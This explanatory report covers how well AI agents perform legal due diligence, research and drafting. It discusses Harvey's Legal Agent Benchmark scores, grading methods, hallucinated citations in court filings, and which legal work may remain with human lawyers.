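# How far AI agents can do legal review and drafting, and what is left for human lawyers

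## Legal document work and what an AI agent does with it

Business lawyers spend much of their time reading contracts, looking up the law, and writing memos, agreements and court papers. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that many law firms spend about half their time reviewing contracts, and puts the usual rate at large American firms at $500 to $900 an hour. Software companies now sell AI agents for this work. A lawyer gives the agent a folder of files and a short instruction, and the agent later returns a finished document.

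### The sale of a company

Most legal document work is review, research or drafting, and the sale of a company calls for all of them. In one fictional deal, a buyer wants to pay $458 million for all the shares in a software firm, Crestview Software Solutions. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) use this deal in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* to illustrate a set of test tasks from their company, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Before the buyer pays, its lawyers carry out due diligence. They search the "data room", an online store of Crestview's contracts and records, for anything that makes the firm worth less than it seems.

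They always look for change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company gets a new owner. A buyer pays for a business with its customers, suppliers and lenders in place, and Theobald (2026) points out in *M&A Vocabulary* that the purchase may make sense only if a single contract survives. The law firm Buren lists the usual rights: to receive notice of the sale, to end or renegotiate the contract, or to withhold consent, in which case the contract may end. A bank may be able to demand more security or early repayment. Some clauses apply only when the company's own shares change hands, while others cover a sale of its parent company, a change of managers, or the transfer of a stated percentage of shares. The reviewer therefore has to read each contract's definitions and compare them across the whole set.

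Hendrycks and colleagues divide this work into two levels. At the lower level, a lawyer finds the relevant clauses and records what they provide. At the higher level, which they call "counseling", an experienced lawyer tells the client what a clause means for its business and what to do about it. For example, one Crestview contract, a licence from a company called Pinnacle, stops being exclusive after a change of control. Finding that clause is lower-level work, while deciding whether a non-exclusive licence is still worth having and whether the price should come down is higher-level work.

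A reviewer needs to do legal research when the contract leaves a question open. For example, many contracts have no change-of-control clause but forbid a party to assign the contract (transfer it to someone else) without consent. Whether a merger counts as an assignment is a question of law. In Delaware, whose law governs many American deals, the answer depends on the clause's wording and the form of the merger. The law firm Weil's *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by “Operation of Law”* explains that a plain ban on assignment does not automatically block a merger. A ban that extends to assignments "by operation of law" generally does apply to a merger in which the contracting company disappears. It does not apply when that company survives, as in a reverse triangular merger, where a subsidiary of the buyer merges into the target.

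That last point was uncertain for a time. A Delaware court declined to rule on it in 2011, then in 2013 dismissed a claim that such a merger breached an anti-assignment clause, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's case note *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. A researcher who found only the 2011 decision would give the client a wrong account of the law. Getting the question wrong can be expensive. In a 2020 case that Weil discusses, the seller of a mining property had a right to a further payment if the mine stayed in operation. The seller's new owner merged the seller into another company without the consent that the contract required, and the court held that the buyer no longer owed the payment to anyone.

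Drafting turns the findings into documents. For Crestview, the first is a report to the deal team and the board, with an executive summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk, and recommendations. The purchase agreement follows. If the Pinnacle licence matters enough, the buyer's lawyers might add a condition that the buyer doesn't have to pay until Pinnacle agrees to keep the licence exclusive. The seller's lawyers will send back changes, so drafting is partly negotiation. In a separate test built on contract negotiations, Harvey grades agents on which edits they make, which they leave out, and what they accept, concede or refer to someone senior.

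### How an agent does the same work

A legal agent is a language model, a program that generates text, that uses tools to work through a legal task in many steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses each step as it goes, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and limits. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, for example to open the Pinnacle licence. The harness opens the file, adds its text to the model's input, and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

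Harvey words its instructions as a partner would when handing work to a junior lawyer, and they average fifty words. For Crestview, the agent has to search the data room for clauses that a change of owner would trigger, judge how far they endanger the sale, and draft a memo advising what to do about them. The public copy of the task, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, comes with 19 Word files, including credit agreements, licences, a lease, an employment contract, a pay plan and an extract from an annual report, and the agent isn't told which of them matter. The task's designers planted nine legal issues in the files. Besides listing clauses, a good report must add up the buyer's total financial exposure, build a timeline for obtaining consents, and reconcile the agreements' conflicting definitions of "change of control".

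In a later paper, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) sort everything the agents did in such runs into six actions: read, search, execute, write, validate and edit. The agents usually read the files first and then run some code. In the Crestview case, this could be a short script that totals the sums due if each contract ends. Next they write the memo. In a smaller share of runs, they then check the draft against the instruction or the files and revise it. Grupen and colleagues compare the steps in the better runs to those of a competent associate, the junior lawyer who would otherwise do the job. Runs in which the agent revised its draft after a check scored higher on average than runs without a check, but this may be partly because stronger models check their drafts more often.

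The harness affects how an agent does this work. *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of Harvey's test by the outside company Vals AI, gives the agent six tools for reading, writing and editing files, finding files by name, searching their text, and running commands on the computer. It also provides three "skills", which are packaged instructions for handling Word documents, spreadsheets and slides. Reading files and running commands make up 93% of the agents' tool calls. Text search accounts for 0.3% because it works badly on Word and Excel formats. When a run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness condenses the earlier part so that the agent can continue. Vals AI also switches off internet access. That suits a review of a closed set of files, but the agent could not look up whether a merger counts as an assignment unless someone had put the relevant legal authority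 in the folder. For real research, it needs a connection to a legal database.

### Chatbots, keyword search and classifiers

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but the lawyer using it decides each next step. Kapoor's *Introducing Agentic AI in Law* (2026) describes a chatbot as waiting for the next prompt while the lawyer connects the answers. With Crestview, a lawyer using a chatbot would upload the Pinnacle licence, ask about it, note the answer, and go on to the next file. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), a sales guide for products of both kinds, recommends chat for asking questions and an agent for delegating a project and reviewing the result.

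Tools also affect an agent's accuracy. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that a model working alone can invent cases and lacks knowledge of legal changes made after its training. An agent can look up a statute in a database, split a long job into parts, keep notes between steps and check its own draft. These measures reduce the errors but don't eliminate them.

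Lawyers searched documents by computer long before language models, and they could miss most of the relevant ones without realizing it, a risk that remains. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM search system on just under 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned these into searches and refined them until the lawyers were satisfied that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and found that, on average, the lawyers had only about 20% of the relevant ones. The lawyers had overestimated their results because 79% of the documents they saw were relevant.

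The searches missed documents because people used different words for the same thing. The lawsuit concerned an accident, which people involved in it called an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another search, Blair and Maron found five different names for one piece of equipment, each in documents that the previous name had led them to, and ran out of time after more than forty hours. An agent can do this kind of search by itself, since it can read a document, notice the new name and search again. It can also stop too early, leaving the lawyer, like the lawyers of 1985, with a plausible set of results and no knowledge of what is missing.

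Classification software learns from examples that people have labelled, so nobody has to guess the right word. Hendrycks and colleagues built a training set for it from 510 contracts, in which law students marked more than 13,000 passages under 41 headings, such as governing law or limits on assignment. The software was meant to highlight the passages a lawyer should read. When they set the best model of 2021 to catch 80% of the relevant passages, 44% of what it highlighted was relevant. Even if its highlighting had been perfect, a lawyer would still have had to weigh the Pinnacle clause against the loan agreements and write the report.

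### Degrees of automation

How a firm uses an agent's work is a separate question from what the agent can do. In assisted work, the lawyer does the job and uses AI for parts of it, such as summarising the Pinnacle licence or suggesting a sentence. In delegated work, the agent does the whole task and a lawyer checks the result before anyone relies on it. In unchecked work, people use the agent's result without a lawyer checking it first.

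Sellers of legal agents mostly have delegated work in mind. Anthropic's own legal department works this way. Employees who want to take on an outside role fill in a form, Claude compares it with the company's conflict-of-interest policy and recommends an answer, and a lawyer approves or rejects it. Claude also drafts privacy assessments from earlier examples, and a lawyer finishes them. Anthropic says this has cut the time from about two hours to thirty minutes.

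Delegated work can become unchecked work without anyone deciding that it should. A partner who reads the Crestview report and opens the contracts it cites will catch a misquoted clause, but this doesn't check for omissions, because nothing in the report points to a clause the agent overlooked. What the reviewer reads is therefore a better guide to how well the work was checked than the firm's label for its process, and a lawyer's professional duty to supervise applies whatever the label.

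### Tasks, jobs and lasting niches

A task is a bounded piece of work with a product at the end, such as the Crestview report. A job is all the tasks and responsibilities a person is hired for. The associate on the Crestview deal also asks the seller's lawyers for a missing schedule, warns the partner that a deadline is slipping, and sits in on the call where the client decides whether to go ahead. Harvey built its test by breaking real client matters into the separate tasks that an associate would receive. Success on such a test is evidence that an agent can do those tasks, but it doesn't establish that the agent could do the associate's job.

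The legal profession could shrink a great deal even if every job in it still included work that only a person does. If agents took over nine-tenths of each associate's hours, one associate could do what remained of ten associates' work, and the firm would need far fewer associates unless demand for legal work grew.

Lawyers do some of their current work only because agents are not yet good enough at it. In November 2026, the best model in Vals AI's test completed 27% of tasks without a failure, so a lawyer has to find and fix the failures in the rest. This role is temporary and shrinks as agents improve. A lasting role is work that would stay with human lawyers even if agents matched them on every document task.

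Human lawyers could keep such a niche for three reasons. First, agents may be unable to do the work. The definition already assumes that agents are as skilled with documents as lawyers are, so this reason can only cover other work, such as judging from a tense phone call whether Pinnacle will really walk away. Second, the rules may not allow agents to do the work, for example where the law reserves legal advice for licensed people or a court requires a human advocate. Third, people may not want agents to do it. Crestview's board, for example, might prefer to hear bad news from a person it knows, even if an agent's advice were as good.

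The grounds can change for different reasons. Technical progress can weaken the first, and people can easily mistake a temporary failing for a permanent one. A legislature, court or bar authority can remove the second. The third depends on clients' preferences, which may shift with price and habit. The grounds also reserve different amounts of work for human lawyers. A rule that only a licensed lawyer may sign a document could take days or a few seconds to satisfy, depending on what the lawyer must do before signing.

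## How often agents finish a legal task without a failure

The model that completed 27% of the tasks in Vals AI's November test met 96.3% of their individual requirements, or criteria. The 96.3% is its criterion pass rate. The 27% is its all-pass rate, which counts only tasks where the work meets every criterion.

The two rates can differ widely because the all-pass rate depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent writes two memos, each graded on 50 criteria. If it meets all 50 in one memo and 46 in the other, its criterion pass rate is 96% and its all-pass rate is 50%. If it misses two criteria in each memo, its criterion pass rate is still 96%, but its all-pass rate is zero. A longer list of criteria can also lower the all-pass rate, since each added criterion is another chance to fail.

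### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Both of Vals AI's figures come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which Harvey published in May 2026 with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Experts wrote more than 75,000 criteria for the tasks, or about 60 per task. Harvey built a pipeline that generates scenarios and documents so it could produce tasks in bulk. Earlier legal benchmarks mostly graded short pieces of reasoning, such as answering a question about one contract.

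Every task, like the Crestview one, has a short instruction, a closed set of files and a document to produce. A second language model, the judge, then compares the agent's document with one criterion at a time and returns pass or fail for each. The criteria cover facts, conclusions, citations, severity ratings, recommendations, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting.

For the sale of Crestview, the list has 57 criteria covering the nine planted issues. Grupen and colleagues split each issue into four to nine criteria on the underlying facts, severity rating, financial exposure and recommended action. The loss of exclusivity under the Pinnacle licence is an easy criterion, while the total exposure and the timeline for consents are harder because the agent has to combine several contracts. Under all-pass grading, an agent that analysed the Pinnacle licence correctly but left out its severity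 rating would score zero, the same as an agent that overlooked the licence and failed every criterion on that issue.

Harvey grades this way because a report that covers eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful. A missing risk could change the price, or come to light after the buyer has paid. Harvey also keeps a private set of 120 tasks, five for each practice area, and most of the published scores come from that set.

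### Scores from May to December 2026

When Grupen and colleagues published their first results on 26 May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with an all-pass rate of 7.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 0.8%. Two weeks later, Harvey (2026) reported 13.3% for Anthropic's new Fable 5 and 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the private tasks with its own software. Fable 5 led again with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks, according to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

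By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 27.1% on Vals AI's leaderboard, and Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open had scored 25% each. Two judges grade all 120 tasks, and the score is the average of their all-pass rates. Argon therefore received 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, five more than each of the next two models. With 120 tasks, the sampling error on a score of this size is about four percentage points, so the top models could easily rank differently on another set of tasks. The general level is more certain, since the seven best models all scored between 21% and 28%.

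Another leaderboard, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, covers the public tasks, which have grown in number since May. It includes 1,749 of them, with more than 100,000 criteria, and the best score is 27.4%. That is close to Vals AI's figure but only weakly confirms it, because anyone can train a model on public tasks, and Harvey offers them partly for that purpose.

The series from 7.1% to 27.1% measures progress only roughly, because the test changed along the way. Harvey removed 17 impossible criteria from the private set and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Until then, up to 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible to pass. Successive models on a single leaderboard give a better comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had an all-pass rate of 16.3% on Vals AI's leaderboard, up from 7.1% for September's GPT-6 Astra. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, the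 rate rose from 8.6% to 15.0%. Another company's November model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed only 5% of Vals AI's tasks.

### False statements that the criteria miss

A list of criteria covers what its writer expected to find in a good document, so a memo can meet every criterion and still describe a clause that the contract doesn't have. In Harvey's studies with lawyers, such errors were a main factor in which outputs the lawyers preferred. Harvey and Artificial Analysis therefore added a second check, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Graders compare each document with the client file and classify false statements as material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, or minor ones, which are real errors but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, however many criteria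 the document meets.

The check changes the ranking a good deal. These four entries, taken from the top ten in early December, run almost in reverse order of their criterion pass rates:

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
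| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If those errors were spread randomly across its documents, only about 19% would be free of them, so about four-fifths could earn no credit. Astra for Law made such an error about once in 33 tasks. A firm that chose between the two by criterion pass rate would pick Muse Spark, whose work is much more likely to mislead a client.

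OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the first version of the product as GPT-6 Astra combined with settings, tools and context for legal work. If version 6.2 is built on GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, the legal configuration adds nearly six points to the all-pass rate, or about seven tasks out of 120, but less than one point to the criterion pass rate. Small improvements in the last few criteria can therefore greatly increase the number of complete documents.

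Graders look for conflicts with the client file, so in research memos they can miss misstatements of law that the file doesn't cover.

### Why the leaderboards can't be compared

The published scores differ in tasks, judges and rules:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Judges | Hallucination check | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | private set | several model families | no | 7.1% |
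| Artificial Analysis, July | 120 private | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November | 120 private, corrected | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | 120 private, latest version | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 20.8% |
| Mercor | 1,749 public | a language model | no | 27.4% |

The harness differs as well. Vals AI uses Harvey's harness with its own fixes. For example, if an agent stops without declaring its work finished, it now gets a reminder, whereas previously the run ended. In July, Artificial Analysis gave agents a simple tool for running code and none of the three skills in Harvey's harness. It also required the exact file name given in the instruction, while Harvey accepts a near match. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.5% in that test and 10.4% in Harvey's.

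These choices can reverse a ranking. Muse Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks on Vals AI's board, compared with 16.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Artificial Analysis's version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 15.0% to 13.1%. The hallucination check probably accounts for most of the reversal, since Wonder Full makes about ten times as many material errors, though the different judges may also contribute. Version 1.1 is more useful to a lawyer who wants work that is faithful to the file, while Vals AI's board is closer to a test of whether the agent covered everything it should have.

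### How failures cluster

The two rates together reveal something that neither does alone. Gemini 4 Argon fails 3.7% of its criteria, so with about 60 criteria per task, its average document has 60 × 0.037, or 2.2, failures. If the failures were independent, like 60 separate throws of a weighted coin, the chance of meeting every criterion would be

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10.

About 10% of tasks would then pass, but 27% did. Failures must bunch together in some documents and leave others clean.

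Part of the difference arises simply because the lists of criteria vary in length. If half the tasks had 40 criteria and half had 80, and failures were independent, 13.5% of tasks would pass, because shortening a list raises the pass rate more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. That is still well below 27%.

The way the experts split each issue into several criteria probably explains more. An agent that overlooks a contract fails every criterion about it. If agents always got an issue entirely right or entirely wrong, a task with nine issues would give them only nine chances to fail, and about 71% of tasks would pass (0.963⁹). The observed 27% lies between that and the rate for fully independent criteria. About 35 independent criteria would give the same rate, which implies that many items on a 60-item list overlap. Some tasks are also harder than others, which raises the pass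 rate too. GPT-6.2 Astra's results show the same pattern. It met 94.6% of the criteria, which would give an all-pass rate of 4% if failures were independent, but it completed 16% of tasks.

By this arithmetic, about a quarter of the documents need no repair and the others contain three failures each on average. A reviewer who finds an error on one issue has reason to recheck the whole issue, since related mistakes are likely nearby. A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If a document has three failures among 60 points, a reviewer who checks ten points at random will miss all three 57% of the time. The odds may be worse in practice, because a reviewer has no list of the points that should be there.

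The number of criteria per task also explains why agents complete far more tasks on another benchmark. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* reports that GPT-6 Astra fully completed 73.4% of its tasks and met 88.9% of the criteria on average. Mercor's sample task, on liability under the US Oil Pollution Act, has three criteria: the correct figure for each of two parties, and the conclusion that the figures are equal. A model that met each of three independent criteria 88.9% of the time would complete 70% of tasks, close to the actual figure. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the same model met 90.6% of the criteria but completed only 8.6% of the tasks. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which tests research questions, the best all-pass rate is 55.8%. An all-pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many criteria a typical task has.

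### Practice areas, cost and checking

Agents do better in some practice areas than in others, but the private set is too small to show by how much. Averaged over the 44 models on Vals AI's board, the all-pass rate is highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%, followed by data privacy and cybersecurity, at 22.5%. The criterion pass rate is highest in intellectual property and corporate mergers, at 94.8% each. With five tasks per area, each task accounts for 20 points of a model's score. Averaging over many models doesn't fix this, because every model faces the same five tasks, so the result partly measures how hard those tasks are.

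Grupen and colleagues divided the legal areas into three equal groups and found that a different model led each group in May. GPT-5.5 led in regulated industries and start-up companies, where agents do more searching. Opus 4.7 led in corporate transactions and funds, and Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and private-client work. Since GPT-5.5 had completed only 2.1% of tasks overall, each lead must have come from a few tasks.

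The cost of running an agent is no longer a good guide to the quality of its work. In May, the best model was also the slowest and most expensive, at about $50.90 and 22 minutes per task. In November, Argon cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes. Muse Ember scored two points lower, but cost 12 cents and took six minutes. Muse Spark Open had the same score as Muse Ember, but cost $13.63 and took about four hours. Large American firms charge $500 to $900 an hour, so running Argon costs about as much as one minute of a lawyer's time. For most firms, the cost of running the agent will therefore matter far less than the cost of checking its work.

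Running a cheap agent several times doesn't remove the need for that check. With a 25% all-pass rate, four attempts at 12 cents each might be expected to produce one complete document for 48 cents, but the lawyer would still have to work out which one it was. All four could also be faulty, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Agents can do some checking themselves. In Harvey's May runs, agents that checked a draft and then changed it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best model's rate was 7.1%. Agents that checked without necessarily revising scored 0.8 points higher, and those that drafted without any later check scored 1.2 points lower. Reading more than 90% of the documents before writing was associated with a gain of 0.4 points, and making five or more tool calls at once with a loss of 0.5. Opus 4.7, the top scorer, also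 rechecked its work most visibly, so part of the gain from checking may come from the model. Testing the same model on the same tasks with and without a revision step would show how much the step itself contributes.

### What a good lawyer would score

None of these leaderboards includes a score for human lawyers. A 2025 Vals AI study compared AI tools with lawyers on simpler tasks, and Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reports that the tools as a group beat the lawyers on document analysis, information retrieval and data extraction. That result doesn't show that AI would beat lawyers on tasks that require a finished report and are graded on 60 criteria.

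A lawyer with a 98% chance of meeting each of 60 independent criteria would meet all of them on 30% of tasks, and one with a 99% chance would do so on 55%. Completing nine tasks in ten would take a 99.8% chance on each criterion. These rates rise if failures cluster. With the equivalent of 35 independent criteria, the lawyer at 98% would complete about half of the tasks, and the one at 99% about 70%. An associate working alone from a fifty-word instruction, without seeing the list of criteria, would probably fail many of the tasks, and law firms review an associate's first draft before sending it out. A low all-pass rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is worse than a junior lawyer.

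The all-pass rate also ignores how serious a failure is. A document scores zero whether it misses a formatting choice or a termination right. Harvey's argument about eight risks out of ten is convincing for risks, but it doesn't extend to every item on a 57-item list, because a client would care far more about some items than others. The rate is a good measure of how often a document could go to a client unedited, but a poor one of how much work the agent saved, since a lawyer can correct a missing severity rating in a minute.

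Artificial Analysis partly fills this gap with a near-pass rate, the share of documents that miss at most one or two criteria. A document with a material hallucination still scores zero. The same criterion pass rate could mean that every failed document had three failures, or that most had one and a few had a dozen, and the lawyer's workload would be very different in each case. If each document had 60 criteria, each passed independently 96.3% of the time, about 62% of documents would have no more than two failures. When failures cluster, fewer documents have a moderate number of them, and more have none or many. Even a near-pass can be serious, since the one missed criterion may cover the largest risk in the deal.

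A complete list of criteria still leaves out some of what lawyers value. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark. It wrote each document at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less deep, precise and complete. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience either scored the documents against expert criteria or picked the better of two. When they compared documents directly, they preferred the one from the higher level 67% of the time. Their scores against the criteria favoured it only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and scoring took more than twice as long. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

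The higher-level documents were usually longer, and lawyers may simply prefer longer documents. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the preference above chance was associated with length. But length may also reflect real quality, since good legal writing often covers more exceptions. The study used a points system with deductions, whereas the Legal Agent Benchmark requires a pass on everything, so the study's results don't show that the newer test ranks agents badly. They do suggest that two documents with the same score can differ in ways an experienced lawyer would notice.

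Thomson Reuters (2026) similarly argues that yes-or-no criteria may miss a document that names the right legal doctrine but applies it wrongly, or one that cites a real case that doesn't support the point. Thomson Reuters sells a rival product, CoCounsel, but Muse Spark 1.3's results support the general concern. Whoever writes the criteria can add one for a foreseeable mistake, such as misapplying a particular doctrine. No list can cover every false statement an agent might make, so the separate hallucination check is useful.

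### How reliable the judges are

The scores also depend on language models judging other models' work. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which several models judged one agent's documents for 40 public tasks on a total of 2,348 criteria. GPT-5.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.7, whose verdicts served as the standard, on 95.7% of criteria. That leaves about two and a half disagreements per task, roughly the number of failures in an average document by Argon. Strong documents probably cause fewer disagreements than those in this study, but the choice of judge can decide whether a borderline document passes.

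When agents are good and judges are careful, judging mistakes probably lower the all-pass rate. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, a perfect document with 60 criteria passes only 55% of the time. Wrongly passing a criterion changes the result only if the document has no other failure. But a lenient judge can raise the rate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had failed.

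Faulty software has also lowered scores. Until Vals AI fixed the problem, the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't tell what an agent had added to or deleted from a contract.

The larger uncertainty is whether the AI judges agree with lawyers. Trivedy and colleagues measured agreement between models, but two models can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues compared how GPT-5.4 and their lawyers ranked the quality levels and found only a weak match. The average correlation was 0.20 when both used criteria and 0.38 when both compared documents directly, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lawyers didn't fully agree with each other either. An individual lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66% of the time, and most of them saw different versions of each document.

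### Harvey's interest in the results

Harvey sells products for the legal work covered by this test, and it also decided what counts as good work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points this out, but adds that it doesn't make the benchmark unreliable. Harvey also sells access to models it scores. When it announced Fable 5's record, it invited customers to switch the model on and listed the new data-retention terms they would have to accept.

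Harvey benefits from rising scores, which encourage firms to buy legal agents. It also benefits if models score poorly on their own, because firms then have a reason to buy software that makes the models more reliable. Harvey concluded from the May results that no single model is enough and that the best products will use several. That conclusion suits Harvey, which offers models from more than one maker. The evidence for it was thin because each model had completed so few tasks.

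The public part of the benchmark offers some protection because anyone can read its tasks, criteria and software, run a model on them and dispute a criterion. LawNext cites Houfu Ang's argument that companies such as Harvey maintain their open-source legal projects almost entirely with their own staff. As a small exception, Harvey accepted Vals AI's correction for tracked changes into the shared code. Outsiders can't inspect the 120 private tasks in the same way, and two of the companies that report scores on them, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, depend on Harvey to find and fix faults such as the 17 impossible criteria.

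## Invented, misdescribed and missing legal authority

A lawyer can check a memo's account of a contract by opening the contract. Checking its account of the law takes longer, because the lawyer has to find out whether a statute, regulation or court decision supports each point, not just whether the citation is genuine. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper by Canadian researchers, treats invented cases as the simplest kind of failure and argues that an authority must support the point for the right jurisdiction, date and court.

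### Four errors about the law

The best-known error is citing a case that doesn't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A less obvious version pairs a case name with a reference number that belongs to another decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 filing in Pennsylvania, in which a lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* under a number that leads to a New York decision, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

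An agent can also misdescribe a real case. In another Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory statements were and where they came from. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision doesn't discuss how a complaint must identify the speaker's defamatory words.

The third error is to rely on a rule that is no longer in force. Suppose an agent drafts a brief today asking a judge to accept a federal regulator's reading of an unclear statute, and cites *Chevron*, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on the point. The case is real and the description may be accurate, but the Court overruled it in 2024.

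The fourth error is to leave out a controlling authority, one that decides the question. A sample question from Vals AI concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer and leased them through a finance company. The cooling units failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulier stopped paying. Under a section of Virginia's commercial code, a business with this type of lease must keep paying once it has accepted the goods, even if they later fail. An answer that omitted this section could correctly describe every case it cited and still put the client in default.

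### What a citation checker can catch

A lookup tool shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers one on CourtListener, its free database of court records. A version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the database. A citator records how later courts have treated each decision, so it would flag *Chevron*. Commercial publishers sell citators by subscription, and Free Law Project is building a free one.

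| Error | Lookup tool | Citator | Reading the cited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | catches it | usually catches it | catches it |
| Misdescribed case | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| Rule no longer in force | misses it | catches it | rarely catches it |
| Missing authority | misses it | misses it | catches it only if a cited case mentions it |

Even when a lookup tool works, someone has to interpret the result. A lawyer who entered the citation number given for *Tinch* would find a real case and have to notice that its name was different. A citation with no match may be genuine but absent from the database. To spot an authority that the draft left out, the reviewer must already know the field or redo the research.

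Language models can do some of the reading. Liu and colleagues tested several of them on 1,300 passages, mostly from appeal briefs filed before 2022, into which they had inserted false citations. The best, GPT-5 with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of misdescribed cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55%. Together with the 84.4%, this implies that only about two in five alarms were correct, so a lawyer would have checked many sound cases unnecessarily. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. In separate briefs that predate language models, the agent also found several errors that lawyers had made.

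### A correction that left the error in place

In January 2026 a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. The other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. He then wrote to the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

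The judge's order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) gives an example of a misdescribed case in the corrected brief. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people such as directors who must act in another's interest, nearly always have a financial stake in line with that of the company they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

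The correction made the error harder to find. A reader can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see in seconds that it isn't there. Without the quotation marks, the sentence could be a fair summary, and the reader has to read the decision to find out. A lookup tool would have passed *Perconti* in both versions.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations before the first filing, but the lawyer who signed the brief did not read the authorities himself. He later had to pay the court $2,500, although his clients won the fee dispute. Other judges have seen the same kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law.

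### Legal Research Bench

Vals AI's Legal Research Bench tests how often agents get the law wrong, using 413 questions about American law. Fifteen practising attorneys, with 15 years' experience on average, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and comes with a model answer, a list of sources and about nine criteria that a correct answer must meet. The benchmark therefore penalises omissions as well as false statements. If the law might change, the question specifies the date as of which it should be answered.

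The agents had five tools, for searching the web, searching court decisions on CourtListener, reading web pages, querying documents they had saved, and submitting an answer. They could spend up to three hours on a question, though 95% of runs ended within about 50 minutes. An answer failed if it missed any criterion or if any source was invalid, including a bad link or one that didn't lead to the authority claimed.

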